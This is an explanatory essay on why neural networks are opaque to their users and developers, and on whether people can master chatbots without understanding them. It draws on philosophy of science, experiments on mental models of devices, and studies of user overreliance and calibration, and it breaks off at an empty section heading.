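# The Opacity of Neural Networks to Their Users, and the Limits of Mastering AI Tools

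## What is opaque about a neural network, and to whom?

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another through a great many small multiplications and additions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, coding assistants, translation services and image generators all run on neural networks. A training procedure adjusted the numbers inside each network until its outputs were right often enough. Developers did not write the rules it follows, and nobody can fully explain how it works. Philosophers and computer scientists call this opacity, meaning that a person cannot follow how the system gets from input to output, even with access to every number in it.

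Mastering a tool means being able to predict it, steer it, notice when it fails and recover from the failure. All of this looks harder when nobody can interpret the tool's inner workings. But several things about a chatbot are opaque to its users, and only some of them are opaque to its developers too.

### From one neuron to a language model

*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) defines a neuron, the unit of a network, as a small function. It multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through an "activation function" that acts as a threshold. The perceptron of 1958, an early version, outputs 1 if the weighted sum exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise.

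Imagine a neuron that controls a staircase light with one switch at the bottom and one at the top. Each switch gives the neuron an input of 1 when it is up and 0 when it is down. Both inputs have a weight of 0.6, and the threshold is 1. With both switches up, the sum is 0.6 × 1 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.2, which exceeds 1, so the neuron outputs 1 and the light goes on. With only one switch up, the sum is 0.6 and the light stays off. With the same weights but a threshold of 0.5, the light goes on when at least one switch is up.

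A real staircase light should be on when exactly one switch is up. No single neuron of this kind can compute that, but three can, in at least two ways. In one network, the first neuron detects "at least one up", the second detects "both up", and the output neuron fires when the first fires and the second does not. In another, the first neuron detects "bottom up, top down", the second detects the reverse, and the output neuron fires if either of them does. These two networks have different weights but give the same output for all four possible inputs, so someone flipping the switches could not tell which one controls the light.

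The toy network is easier to understand than a chatbot because four tests cover all of its behaviour and a person chose its weights to give every neuron a meaning.

In a network of any size, training sets the weights. It starts from more or less arbitrary values, compares the network's output with the right answer, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose a neuron without a threshold has a single weight of 0.3, receives the input 2 and should output 1. It outputs 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, so the squared error is 0.16. The slope of that error with respect to the weight is 2 × (0.6 − 1) × 2 = −1.6. Subtracting one tenth of the slope from the weight raises it to 0.46, which brings the output to 0.92 and reduces the squared error to 0.0064. Training repeats this over an enormous number of examples, adjusting all the weights at once.

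A language model is a neural network that learned in this way to continue text. It takes in the text as numbers and outputs a score for every word fragment that might come next. During training, the right answer is the fragment that came next in an existing document. Later training, for instance on people's ratings of answers, turns the model into an assistant. To produce an answer, the service picks a fragment, usually partly at random, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The weights stay the same from one answer to the next, while the activations, which are the numbers the neurons output along the way, differ with every input.

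If a neural network has one billion weights and uses each once per word fragment, a person redoing its calculations by hand, at one multiplication a second, would need about 32 years for each fragment. Large models today have many times more weights.

### Why the weights are not an explanation

A neural network is opaque mainly because nobody can say how it is assessing its input, not simply because it is large. In 1977 the mathematicians Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved by computer that four colours suffice for any map. Their program had to check 1,834 cases and ran for over a month, and no human can go through its steps. Yet Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, point out that Appel and Haken could have said at any moment which case the program was on and how far it had got in looking for a colouring, because it worked the way they would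 have. Duede and Davey then imagine a neural network that learned from examples to sort maps into four-colourable and not, and that has never made a mistake. An observer might know which map the network is processing, but nobody could say how it is assessing the map.

Anyone with the file can inspect a neural network's calculation, but not its reasoning, if there is any. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, calls deep neural networks "fully transparent" mathematically, because every weight can be inspected, but "semantically unintelligible", because in general nobody can translate the formula into statements about the things it deals with. In the staircase network, one could write "both up" next to a neuron, but most neurons in a language model have no such description, and a single number may contribute to thousands of unrelated answers. Creel, in *Transparency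 in Complex Computational Systems*, makes the same point about image recognition. With a smaller network, one could trace every neuron's response to a new picture and so predict the label, but still not know why the network got the label right or how much each neuron contributed.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify the parts inside a network and what each one does, and they have labeled some parts of some models. But *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a "significant explanatory gap" between a network's low-level mechanisms and any account of what the network does.

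Training is understood in the sense that people know the procedure, and Duede and Davey note that students in a first machine-learning course often have to program it themselves. But someone can know the rule for one step without knowing what millions of steps will do. Stein and Raidl call this second gap "learning opacity", and their examples are effects that surprised the people running the training. In one of them, "grokking", a network first memorises its examples and only much later, abruptly, begins to get new cases right.

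### Where the opacity comes from

Whether a process is opaque depends on who is looking at it, and when. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, gave the definition that most later writers start from. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". It is *essentially* opaque to that person if their nature makes it impossible to know them all. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, observes that people use "opacity" sometimes for a property of systems and sometimes for the situation of the people who face them. Humphreys's definition fits the second use, so the same model can be opaque to its user and less so to its developer, or opaque now and less so in ten years.

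Read strictly, the definition makes nearly everything opaque to nearly everyone, even pocket calculators. Whether something is opaque depends mostly on what counts as "relevant," and that varies. In Humphreys's example of a mathematical proof, one reader needs a certain step to be convinced, while another finds it too trivial to mention.

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how much notice her landlord must give her, and it answers two months. Last week it answered one month to the same question, and she wants to know why.

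The best-known list of reasons for the tenant's ignorance comes from Jenna Burrell (2016). *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) summarises it as corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and scale and complexity. The company might keep secret an instruction, added since last week, to assume a particular country unless the user names one. Technical illiteracy could keep her from learning even what the company discloses. Its documentation may state that the service picks its words partly at random, which alone could explain the changed answer, but she would have to find the page and understand the setting. Scale and complexity would remain an obstacle even if the company disclosed everything and an engineer helped her. Neither of them could say which of the model's calculations made "two" more likely than "one", or whether those calculations had anything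 to do with tenancy law.

These sources of opacity can occur separately. COMPAS, a program US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, is a black box because it is proprietary. Doboszewski and Elder, citing Cynthia Rudin, report that its documentation suggests it is not too complex to understand. By contrast, anyone may download the weights of an open-weight language model, but nobody can understand the model by reading them.

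Creel sets aside secrecy and lack of expertise and asks what skilled people with full access still fail to know. She distinguishes three levels of knowledge, and a person may have any one without the others.

Functional transparency means knowing which algorithm the system carries out. In general, nobody knows whether the model applied a rule for the tenant's country, blended the rules of several countries, or reproduced the phrase that most often follows such questions. Creel notes that a learning system involves two algorithms, the one that guides the learning and the one that results from it. The tenant's answer came from the second, but textbooks describe the first.

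Structural transparency means knowing how the code brings the algorithm about. For Creel, this requires understanding how the code produces the result, not just being able to read it. Engineers can read the program that runs a language model fairly easily. But the program would be the same whether the weights produced excellent legal advice or gibberish, so reading it explains almost nothing about the model's answers on notice periods.

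Run transparency means knowing what happened on one particular occasion when a program ran, including what happened with the hardware and the data. In Creel's example, cosmic rays flip bits in a telescope carried by a balloon and corrupt its data, a fault that studying the algorithm would not reveal. In the tenant's case, the run consists of the version of the model, the complete text that went into it and the random draws that picked the words. A company can record nearly all of this, and the records may well explain why this week's answer differs from last week's, which is what she wants to know. If they showed a new instruction or a new model, she would have a likely cause, and nobody would need to understand the network's inner workings to find it.

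### What users cannot see and developers can

Doboszewski and Elder call opacity "perspectival" when it arises only for some users of an algorithm. They contrast it with the opacity of complex computation, which affects all users equally. Chatbots have a lot of perspectival opacity.

The model always receives more than what the user typed. The company, or another business that builds on its model, usually places a system prompt before the user's text, which can include the current date and instructions on tone, forbidden topics and how to handle certain requests. Many services also store notes from earlier conversations and insert some of them. If the tenant mentioned in spring that she was moving to Scotland, that remark may have shaped the answer she received.

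A service can send questions that look easy to a small, cheap model and the rest to a larger one, all under one product name. Many models also produce a chain of thought, which is intermediate text that works through a problem before the final answer. The company may show this text, show a summary of it, or hide it. It can also replace the weights, rewrite the system prompt or change a setting overnight without telling anyone.

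All of this is recorded somewhere as text, logs or version numbers, so companies could show it to users without solving any scientific problem. They may have other reasons to withhold it, such as competitors who would copy it or people who would use it to get around safeguards. Even if companies disclosed it all, users would see each item without learning what effect it had.

| What the user does not see | What a company could reveal tomorrow | What would still take new science |
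|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Its full text | How the model turns an instruction into a different answer |
| Stored memory | The notes that entered this conversation | What use the model made of them |
| Choice of model | Name and version of the model that answered | Why two models differ on this question |
| Chain of thought | The intermediate text itself | Whether that text reports what in fact produced the answer |
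| Unannounced changes | A dated log of changes | Which untested answers a change will alter |
| Weights | The whole file | Which weights carry which meaning |

Experiments can narrow the right-hand column a little. Someone with access can ask the tenant's question a hundred times with an instruction and a hundred times without it, then compare how often each answer appears. This would show whether the instruction matters, which may be all the tenant needs to know. It would not show how the instruction affects the answers, or what it will do to a question that nobody has tried.

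A user who downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home avoids most of the opacity in the middle column. She writes the system prompt herself, no one changes the model without her knowledge, and she can see the chain of thought. The model is then opaque to her in roughly the same ways as it is to the people who trained it.

### A matter of principle, or of present ignorance?

Whether that remainder must stay opaque is in dispute. Humphreys thought the computations behind most simulations essentially opaque, because they are too fast and complex for any group of humans to reproduce or understand in practice. Creel replies that speed doesn't make them opaque, since one can study the logs afterwards. Length is a better reason, because checking a long enough program line by line would take more than a lifetime. But even for a reader who lived long enough, she argues, following every step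 would not be enough to see how the steps together produce the result.

Humphreys also conceded that if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that only computers can now work through, the opacity in those cases would disappear. This weakens his word "essentially", since on that view new mathematics could remove at least some of the opacity.

He was more pessimistic about neural networks. In his later position, as Ratti (2026) reconstructs it in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, the machine builds its own internal representations and spreads them across the network, and humans have no way to translate them into their own concepts. Ratti rejects this pessimism, arguing that scientists keep control over other parts of the work, but that control does not make the representations any more readable.

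Stein and Raidl offer a more specific argument for limits. Training is very sensitive to the initial weights, much as a ball on the ridge of a roof may roll down either side after the slightest nudge. It also feeds its own results back into itself and depends heavily on the data. Without these properties it would no longer be the same kind of learning, so some of the opacity "may hence be irreducible". This seems right, but it only concerns how the weights came about. We could still find out what the finished weights do even if we could never retrace that history, although Stein and Raidl expect that understanding one would most likely help us understand the other.

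Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, hold that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque both in practice and in principle. However, they count as opacity in principle cases where the governing mathematics or natural laws are not yet known, which later discoveries could remedy. They also include cases where the system determined part of its own program without human oversight, but who wrote a program is a separate question from whether anyone can come to understand it.

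Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. They say mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if a "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" holds, which they offer as a conjecture.

Neither camp has a proof, and much of their disagreement is about what would count as understanding. If one person must grasp every relevant step, large networks will always be opaque because of their size. If it is enough to have a much shorter description that leaves out most of the numbers and still predicts what the network does, then whether large networks can be understood is an open empirical question. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water and produces only a "mountain of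 computer tape", in which nobody would recognise turbulence or temperature. The example is usually used to support the pessimists, but physicists know what to look for in the tape because they had the concepts of turbulence and temperature before anyone could track a molecule. Researchers are still looking for the equivalent of temperature inside a language model, and they cannot be sure that there is one.

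## Can a person master a device without knowing how it works?

People often master tools without understanding how they work. A violinist can play for fifty years without learning how a bow makes a string vibrate, and most drivers could not explain how pressing the pedal turns the wheels. If this ignorance does no harm with a violin or a car, it may do no harm with a chatbot.

The violinist has all four of the abilities that make up mastery. She can predict the note before she plays it, steer the instrument towards the note she wants, notice when it comes out flat, and recover by sliding her finger up the string. All this takes functional understanding, which means knowing what a thing does under which conditions. She can do without structural understanding, which means knowing which internal parts and processes make it do that. (Creel's "functional transparency" asks for more than functional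 understanding, because it requires knowing the algorithm. A person can gain functional understanding just by watching what a device does.)

### Skill without theory

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, observed that people can ride a bicycle or swim without being able to explain how they keep their balance or stay afloat. Trying to explain can even interfere with the skill. Polanyi argues that focusing wholly on one detail destroys the meaning it had as part of a whole. A violinist who starts thinking about her left elbow, for example, may lose track of the phrase she is playing.

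Although the cyclist cannot explain her own skill, any mechanic can explain the parts of her bicycle. Polanyi's examples show that people can master something without being able to state what they know, but not that they can master a machine that nobody can explain.

The microscope is a closer parallel. In *Microscopes* (1983), the philosopher Ian Hacking argued that making a microscope takes theory but using one does not. Hardly any biologists know enough optics to satisfy a physicist. Some microscopes show lopsided fringes around objects, and although theory can explain the fringes, biologists can learn to ignore them from practice alone. They learn mostly by manipulating the specimen. Hacking describes pushing a tiny glass needle into a cell, turning a screw and watching the fluid ooze from its tip. Someone who has done this has good reason to believe that the part of the cell they injected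 is where the image shows it.

Hacking supposes that no one knew how a microscope works until Ernst Abbe explained the role of diffraction in 1873. Even the people who made microscopes assumed that ordinary refraction produced the image. By then people had been using microscopes for some two centuries, with mixed results. Into the 1860s, there were serious debates about whether the globules they saw belonged to living tissue or, as was in fact the case, came from the instrument. Few memorable discoveries date from before 1860. Better theory was only part of the reason that results improved, and Hacking gives more of the immediate credit to aniline dyes, which made transparent tissue visible. Microscopists could work without a correct theory, but for a long time they could not always tell when an image was misleading.

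### The control-panel experiments

In *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, Kieras and Bovair (1983) tested whether knowing how a device works inside helps people operate it. They used a panel with a power switch, a three-way selector, two push buttons and four lights. A computer read the switches and controlled the lights, and the aim was always to make one particular light flash. Forty people learned ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for faults. Under some faults, people could still make the light flash by another route; otherwise, the right response was to report the failure and shut the panel down.

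Twenty of these people, the rote group, learned only the steps. The other twenty, the diagram group, first read an explanation, studied a diagram and had to pass a quiz. They learned that the panel fired the phasers of the starship *Enterprise*. Power flowed from the ship through a booster to a main and a secondary accumulator, which stored it. The selector connected one accumulator or the other to the phasers, and each accumulator had its own firing button. The lights showed whether power was coming in, whether the booster was working, whether the main accumulator was working and whether the phasers were firing. The secondary accumulator had no light. The explanation did not cover how a booster or an accumulator works inside. Both groups then received the same training in the procedures.

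Three tests followed, two on the same day and one about a week later, all without the diagram on the wall.

| Average result | Diagram group | Rote group |
|---|---|---|
| Time to learn one procedure | 194 seconds | 270 seconds |
| Errors per procedure during guided practice | 0.44 | 0.93 |
| Correct responses, all three tests | 80% | 67% |
| Correct responses after a week | 78% | 71% |
| Short-cuts after a week, where one existed | 48% | 16% |
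| Time to carry out a procedure as taught | 16.8 seconds | 20.1 seconds |

The short-cuts existed because Kieras and Bovair had deliberately included unnecessary steps in some of the procedures they taught. For instance, both groups learned to set the selector and press the firing button before reporting a dead booster. Someone who remembered the diagram could tell from the dark booster light that nothing further along had power, and could report the fault at once.

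Learning the diagram took 1,141 seconds on average and saved about 760 seconds over the ten procedures, so the diagram group spent more time in total. At 76 seconds saved per procedure, it would have needed 15 procedures to break even. On most procedures the groups did not differ reliably, but on the first one that required switching to the other accumulator, the diagram group took 183 seconds and the rote group took 390.

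Knowing the diagram also caused some mistakes. The diagram group made fewer errors on the tests than the rote group, 174 against 300, but more of their errors came from failing to press a firing button: about 49 (28%), against about 15 (5%) in the rote group. These people had wrongly concluded that the panel could not work, so they never tried it. At other times, the diagram group failed to use what they knew. When the phasers were dead but the main accumulator's light was on, switching accumulators was pointless according to the diagram, yet 80% of the group tried it.

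In a second experiment, ten people had to work out the procedures for themselves while thinking aloud. The five who had studied the diagram first made the light flash after 7.4 actions on average, using a route that takes at least 7. Four of the other five first found a route that takes only 5 actions, but they needed 26 on average to find it. Several of them worked through the controls from left to right. Some called the panel random or suspected the experimenters of changing the rules.

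With practice, the people without the diagram largely caught up. They needed 23.1 actions per fault on their first round, 10.7 on the second and 8.2 on the third. The diagram group started at 9.2 and reached 8.4 on the second. By then the people without the diagram also had a mental model, a working picture that let them predict the panel, although three of the five were still not performing steadily when their time ran out. The experiment was very small, and trial and error works well when, as here, the same ten situations come up in every round.

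### Which facts about the inside helped

The diagram group had received an entertaining story as well as a wiring plan, and either might have made the difference. Kieras (1984), in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, separated their effects with thirty new sessions on a similar panel. Ten people got both the diagram and the story. Ten got only the diagram, with part names such as "buffer" and "pulser" that revealed nothing about the parts' purpose. Five got the imaginary physics of phasers, including antimatter, dilithium crystals and "energon rings", but nothing about the controls. Five got no explanation.

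Both groups with the wiring plan averaged 6.3 actions to deal with a situation. The people who knew only the physics averaged 17.7, and those who knew nothing averaged 24.3. Kieras found no statistically reliable benefit from the story, but with only five people in each of the last two groups, he could easily have missed a modest one.

The useful knowledge was which parts connect to each other and which control sits on each path. The physics was much less useful because people could not work out from it which button to press. Kieras also wrote a computer program that found the procedures using only the diagram and some general rules about the flow of power.

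Kieras and Bovair had drawn much the same conclusion from their own results. Knowing how a device works inside helps when the user can infer from it what to do, and that knowledge can be quite superficial. It matters most when the steps a person has learned are no longer enough, for instance because something has broken, the goal is new or the person has half forgotten the procedure. People don't need it to use a telephone, since making a call takes a few obvious steps.

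By this standard, many true facts about language models are no more useful to a user than the energon rings. Knowing how training adjusts the weights, for instance, doesn't help the tenant ask about her notice period. Knowing about the stored notes from earlier conversations would help her much more, because she could then delete the one about Scotland or state which country she lives in.

A company could draw such a diagram for everything that happens before the text enters the network. But nobody can extend it through the network to the answer "two months", and a chatbot has no light that goes dark when the answer is wrong. For the network itself, users have to rely on practice, as the rote group did.

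### When to trust a feel for a tool

Practice can produce very good intuitions or confident errors. Gary Klein had spent much of his career studying experts such as fire commanders, who often find a good plan without comparing options. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career running experiments in which intuition went wrong. They expected to disagree, but in their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they reported that they mostly agreed about when to trust an intuition.

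They adopt Herbert Simon's view that intuition is recognition. Some cue in a situation brings a stored pattern to mind, and the pattern supplies the answer. This works only if the environment is regular enough to offer reliable cues and the person has had enough opportunity to learn them. Learning them takes experience and good feedback, which teaches most when it is prompt and clear enough for the learner to connect it with what she did.

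Nurses in newborn intensive care met both conditions. They could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they could not say how. Researchers who questioned them about particular cases found a range of cues, a few of which were the opposite of the signs in adults. Experts who made long-range political forecasts, by contrast, did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein think the task is impossible because history is too complex, so more experience would not have helped.

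An environment can be regular even when individual outcomes are uncertain. Poker involves luck, but players can learn which bets are favourable. So randomness in a chatbot's choice of words does not by itself prevent users from developing a feel for the chatbot.

Misleading feedback is a worse problem. Kahneman and Klein retell the case of an early twentieth-century physician who often had a hunch that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, which infected them and made his predictions come true.

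People also cannot tell by introspection whether an intuition comes from skill. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Even after statistics from the training school showed him that the assessments had almost no predictive value, he felt just as sure about each new candidate.

A violin meets both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions about as well as any tool can. The same finger position and bow stroke produce nearly the same note every time, and the player hears it immediately. A teacher can hear a slightly flat note that a beginner may miss.

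A chess engine, a program that recommends moves, is very opaque, and strong ones now use neural networks to judge positions. An amateur cannot predict its moves in detail, because anyone who could would play as well as it does. But she can master it by learning how far to trust it, even if she remains a poor chess player. She can learn this because the rules of chess stay the same and every game ends in a clear result. If a recommendation puzzles her, she can play the move she prefers and let the engine reply. If she is checkmated a few moves later, she can see what was wrong with her move without understanding how the engine found its replies.

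Whether a person can master a chatbot without knowing how it works depends on the task. Kahneman and Klein describe "fractionated expertise", in which professionals are skilled at some parts of their work but not others. Auditors, for example, may be good with accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. A chatbot's user is likely to develop similarly uneven skill. If she asks for a small program, she can run it and see within seconds whether it fails outright. But if the program runs and mishandles only a rare case, she may not discover the fault for years.

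The tenant gets even less feedback. Suppose she only has to give one month's notice and the chatbot tells her two. She pays an extra month's rent, the landlord has no reason to complain, and she never finds out. If the chatbot makes the opposite mistake, the landlord will probably object within days. After many such questions, she would know roughly how often the chatbot gets her into trouble with other people, but she would have no idea how often it costs her money. The company might also have replaced the model several times by then.

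### Judgment in place of understanding

Wood and Rebera are more hopeful about intuition. They argue, using mainly military examples, that practical judgment, virtue and intuition can let people use opaque systems responsibly even if they know little about how the systems work.

Wood and Rebera argue that rules in any practical field have exceptions, and that recognising an exception takes more than applying another rule. An experienced officer sees what matters in a situation, including things that nobody thought to write down. Wood and Rebera think people can also use this ability to understand an opaque AI system. An operator can learn what the system can do and how it behaves near its limits, much as a skilled animal handler picks up subtle cues about what an animal is likely to do.

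A user needs some functional knowledge of a system, meaning at least a rough idea of what it does, what mistakes it might make and how serious those would be. She should not deploy the system without this knowledge, and if she has only a little, she should restrict it, for instance to a certain area and period.

Even a knowledgeable user should avoid opaque systems by default. Wood and Rebera treat judgment as a finite resource that runs down with fatigue and stress. They imagine a commander who can handle the present threat herself but expects to be overwhelmed if the enemy opens another front. If neither her colleagues nor more transparent systems can relieve her, she may hand some tasks to an opaque system to save her judgment for the rest. Knowing when she has reached that point takes honesty and the courage to admit her limits. A superior should take the decision away from an officer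 who lacks these qualities.

The default seems sensible, and a user can follow it without understanding neural networks. The comparison with animal handling is weaker, because a handler gets feedback constantly and the commander may not. Wood and Rebera mention launching interceptors and analysing surveillance data among the tasks she might hand over. Everyone will know if an interceptor fails to stop a missile, but if the analysis overlooks a hidden unit that later moves away, nobody will learn of the mistake. She could work with that system for years, and each day without a noticed mistake would seem to confirm that it was reliable.

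The same gap affects a case that Wood and Rebera use to show the value of human oversight. An object-recognition system flags an unarmed person as a threat, and a human looks at the footage, sees no weapon and prevents a tragedy. This check catches false alarms, but if people look only at the footage that the system flags, they will not discover an armed person it missed. Good character may make the commander willing to admit that she could be missing something, but she still would not know what it was.

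The default also conflicts somewhat with the practice that intuition needs. If officers use an opaque system only when their own judgment is about to reach its limit, they will have few chances to get to know it, and most of those will come in the hardest situations. Wood and Rebera want operators to train with their systems, which could make up for some of this, but an exercise gives feedback mainly on the mistakes its organisers thought to include.

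The commander's estimate of her remaining judgment has a similar weakness. Wood and Rebera propose that someone who delegated tasks should end the day with almost no judgment left, and that if she has more left, she delegated too much. But she has no way to measure her judgment, so she would have to rely on how she feels, and Kahneman's experience with the officer candidates suggests that such feelings are a poor guide.

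Wood and Rebera present their approach as a supplement to technical and institutional safeguards, and here those safeguards would have to supply the missing feedback. Doboszewski and Elder, writing about astronomy, also hold that people can trust a method without knowing how it works, citing Hacking's microscopes. But they would trust opaque machine-learning methods only where other methods provide independent checks on the results. The astronomers who made the first images of black holes already did this with more conventional software. They ran several imaging methods on the same data, trusted the ring that the methods agreed on, and treated the positions of bright spots on it as artifacts because they changed from one method to another. Similarly, the commander could have analysts search a random sample of the material that the system passed over to estimate how often it misses things,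 which she could not learn from years of reading its reports.

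## How well do users predict what an AI system will do?

In most experiments, users trust chatbots too much and are bad at telling which answers to trust. They also tend to misjudge how well they did with a chatbot's help. There are exceptions, and much of the evidence comes from models that companies have since replaced. But better models would not remove every cause of these errors.

### Where the first mental model comes from

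A new user has to base her predictions on something she already knows. If she thinks of a chatbot as a search engine, she will expect it to have found its answer somewhere and assume that any court case it cites exists. But a language model can produce a citation just by continuing the text, whether or not the case exists. Such inventions are called hallucinations.

Analogies with other software can mislead experienced people too. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2027), a plan for a research workshop, gives an example involving a coding agent, an AI system that reads and edits files by itself. Programmers often use a file called .gitignore to list the files that their version-control software should leave out. A programmer who assumes that this list also stops the agent from reading those files may unknowingly send sensitive data to another company.

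Because a chatbot converses, users also compare it to a person. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a video of under five minutes could strengthen this comparison. The 470 participants saw a video presenting language models as machines, as tools or as companions, or saw no video. They then rated how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or feeling tired. Those who saw the companion video gave higher ratings than the other groups. In a second study with 604 people, the companion video had the same effect, and the machine video made people less likely, at least right after watching, to rely on answers that contradicted themselves.

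Thinking of the chatbot as a person also affects what users do after it makes a mistake. *How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 10,536 messages from 36 undergraduates. An apology from ChatGPT was the best predictor that a student would use it more the following week. A person's apology gives us some reason to expect more care next time, but a chatbot's is much weaker evidence of that because its weights stay the same. The sample is small, though, and the students who received apologies may simply have been the ones engaged enough to complain.

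Ammari and colleagues also summarise a 2025 study by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro of how people react to nonsensical answers. Users who had a background in computer science or used language models heavily saw such an answer as an error and carried on. Novices thought the model had acted of its own accord, which they found uncanny and which made them afraid of AI in general. The experienced users' interpretation is more useful because it lets them recover. However, recognising an error is not the same as predicting the next one, and nonsense is the easiest kind of error to recognise.

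### Generalising from one answer to the next

Nobody can test a chatbot on every question, so users generalise from the answers they have seen. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) warns that people can give too much weight to striking experiences, and that a system which attempts every task can seem competent at all of them.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people generalise. They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise it, so the researchers focused on pairs that were more likely to have an effect. They collected 18,972 responses in all.

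People changed their expectations in ways that would make sense if the model were a human expert. Seeing a wrong answer about chemistry, for example, was likely to change what they expected on a question about metabolism. A right answer to an easy question did little to raise their confidence about a hard one, but a wrong answer to an easy question lowered their confidence in the model. Wrong answers changed people's expectations more often than right answers did.

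Language models often break this pattern. Llama-2 70B, an open-weight model from 2023, correctly calculated a quantity in economics but failed at basic arithmetic. It also correctly tracked the position of each player in a football match, then got a nearly identical problem wrong. People who saw the correct answer in each pair became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

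This can make a more capable model worse for its user. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that both do arithmetic perfectly. The weaker one can do nothing else, while the stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students usually learn first.

Suppose a user has 40 questions in arithmetic, 30 in single-variable calculus and 30 in multivariable calculus. She tries the weaker model, sees that it can only do arithmetic, and gives it those 40 questions, which it gets right. She then tries the stronger model on a multivariable problem. It succeeds, so she concludes that it can do mathematics and gives it all 100 questions. It gets 70 right and 30 wrong.

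Which model serves her better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If each right answer earns one point and wrong answers carry no penalty, the stronger model wins by 70 to 40. With a one-point penalty, they tie at 40. With a five-point penalty, the stronger model scores 70 − 150 = −80, while the weaker one still scores 40. The stronger model would do at least as well on any fixed set of questions. It does worse with the five-point penalty only because she chose which questions to give it, and its success misled her.

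A careful user would require more confidence in the model when errors carry a larger penalty. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses α points, and she thinks the model will be right with probability *p*, she expects to gain *p* − α(1 − *p*) points. This is positive only if *p* is above α/(1 + α), so she should require more than 50% confidence when α is 1, and more than 99% when α is 99.

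Vafa and colleagues scored eight real models on how well people's expectations matched the models' answers, giving errors more weight at higher thresholds. A score of 1 would mean that people fully trusted every right answer and fully distrusted every wrong one.

| Model | Score at a 50% threshold | At 90% | At 95% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
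| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, had the best score at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%. But the reversal is small, and GPT-4 still led at 90%. At 99%, the score depends almost entirely on how much people distrust wrong answers. Judging from the figures, people's average confidence in those answers was a little over 60% for both GPT-4 and Alpaca. The score is also normalised so that making fewer errors barely improves GPT-4's result, so it does not show that a cautious user would be better off with Alpaca.

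Vafa and colleagues also used a small language model, trained on the survey responses, to estimate people's expectations for this comparison. The survey did not name any model, and these were not the expectations of people who had used GPT-4. The experiment is convincing evidence of how people generalise, but only weak evidence of how often this makes a better model the worse choice.

### Confidence and accuracy

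Calibration is the match between how confident someone is and how often they are right. Suppose a user feels 90% sure of each of 50 answers and 60% sure of each of another 50. If 45 of the first group and 30 of the second are right, she is perfectly calibrated. If only 30 and 25 are right, she was too confident by 30 percentage points on the first group and by 10 on the second. Her expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, 20 points.

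Users need to be able to tell a chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones, and calibration alone doesn't ensure that they can. If a chatbot is right 70% of the time and a user feels 70% sure of every answer, she is perfectly calibrated but has no idea which answers to check. To measure how well a user can tell the difference, researchers calculate how often she was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect discrimination would score 1.

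In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a question with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. They compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it gave to the possible answers.

People's confidence was much less well calibrated than the models' own, and on multiple-choice questions the main reason was people's overconfidence. People were also only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring between 0.59 and 0.60 on the three models tested, while the models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The models' internal confidence therefore contained information about likely errors that did not reach the user.

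The overconfidence may partly reflect the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Someone who roughly knew how often these models were right on ordinary questions would have looked overconfident here. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why people had trouble telling which answers were wrong.

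Longer explanations made people more confident without making them any better at spotting errors. Steyvers and colleagues varied the length from around 100 words to a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". Discrimination between right and wrong answers was about the same, at 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statements. People were less confident when the answer began with "I am not sure", and when such phrases matched the model's internal confidence, people's own confidence became a better guide to whether the answer was right.

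On the multiple-choice questions, people then gave their own answers and went along with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Most of them knew little about the subjects, as is often true of people who ask a chatbot for help.

### Judging one's own work

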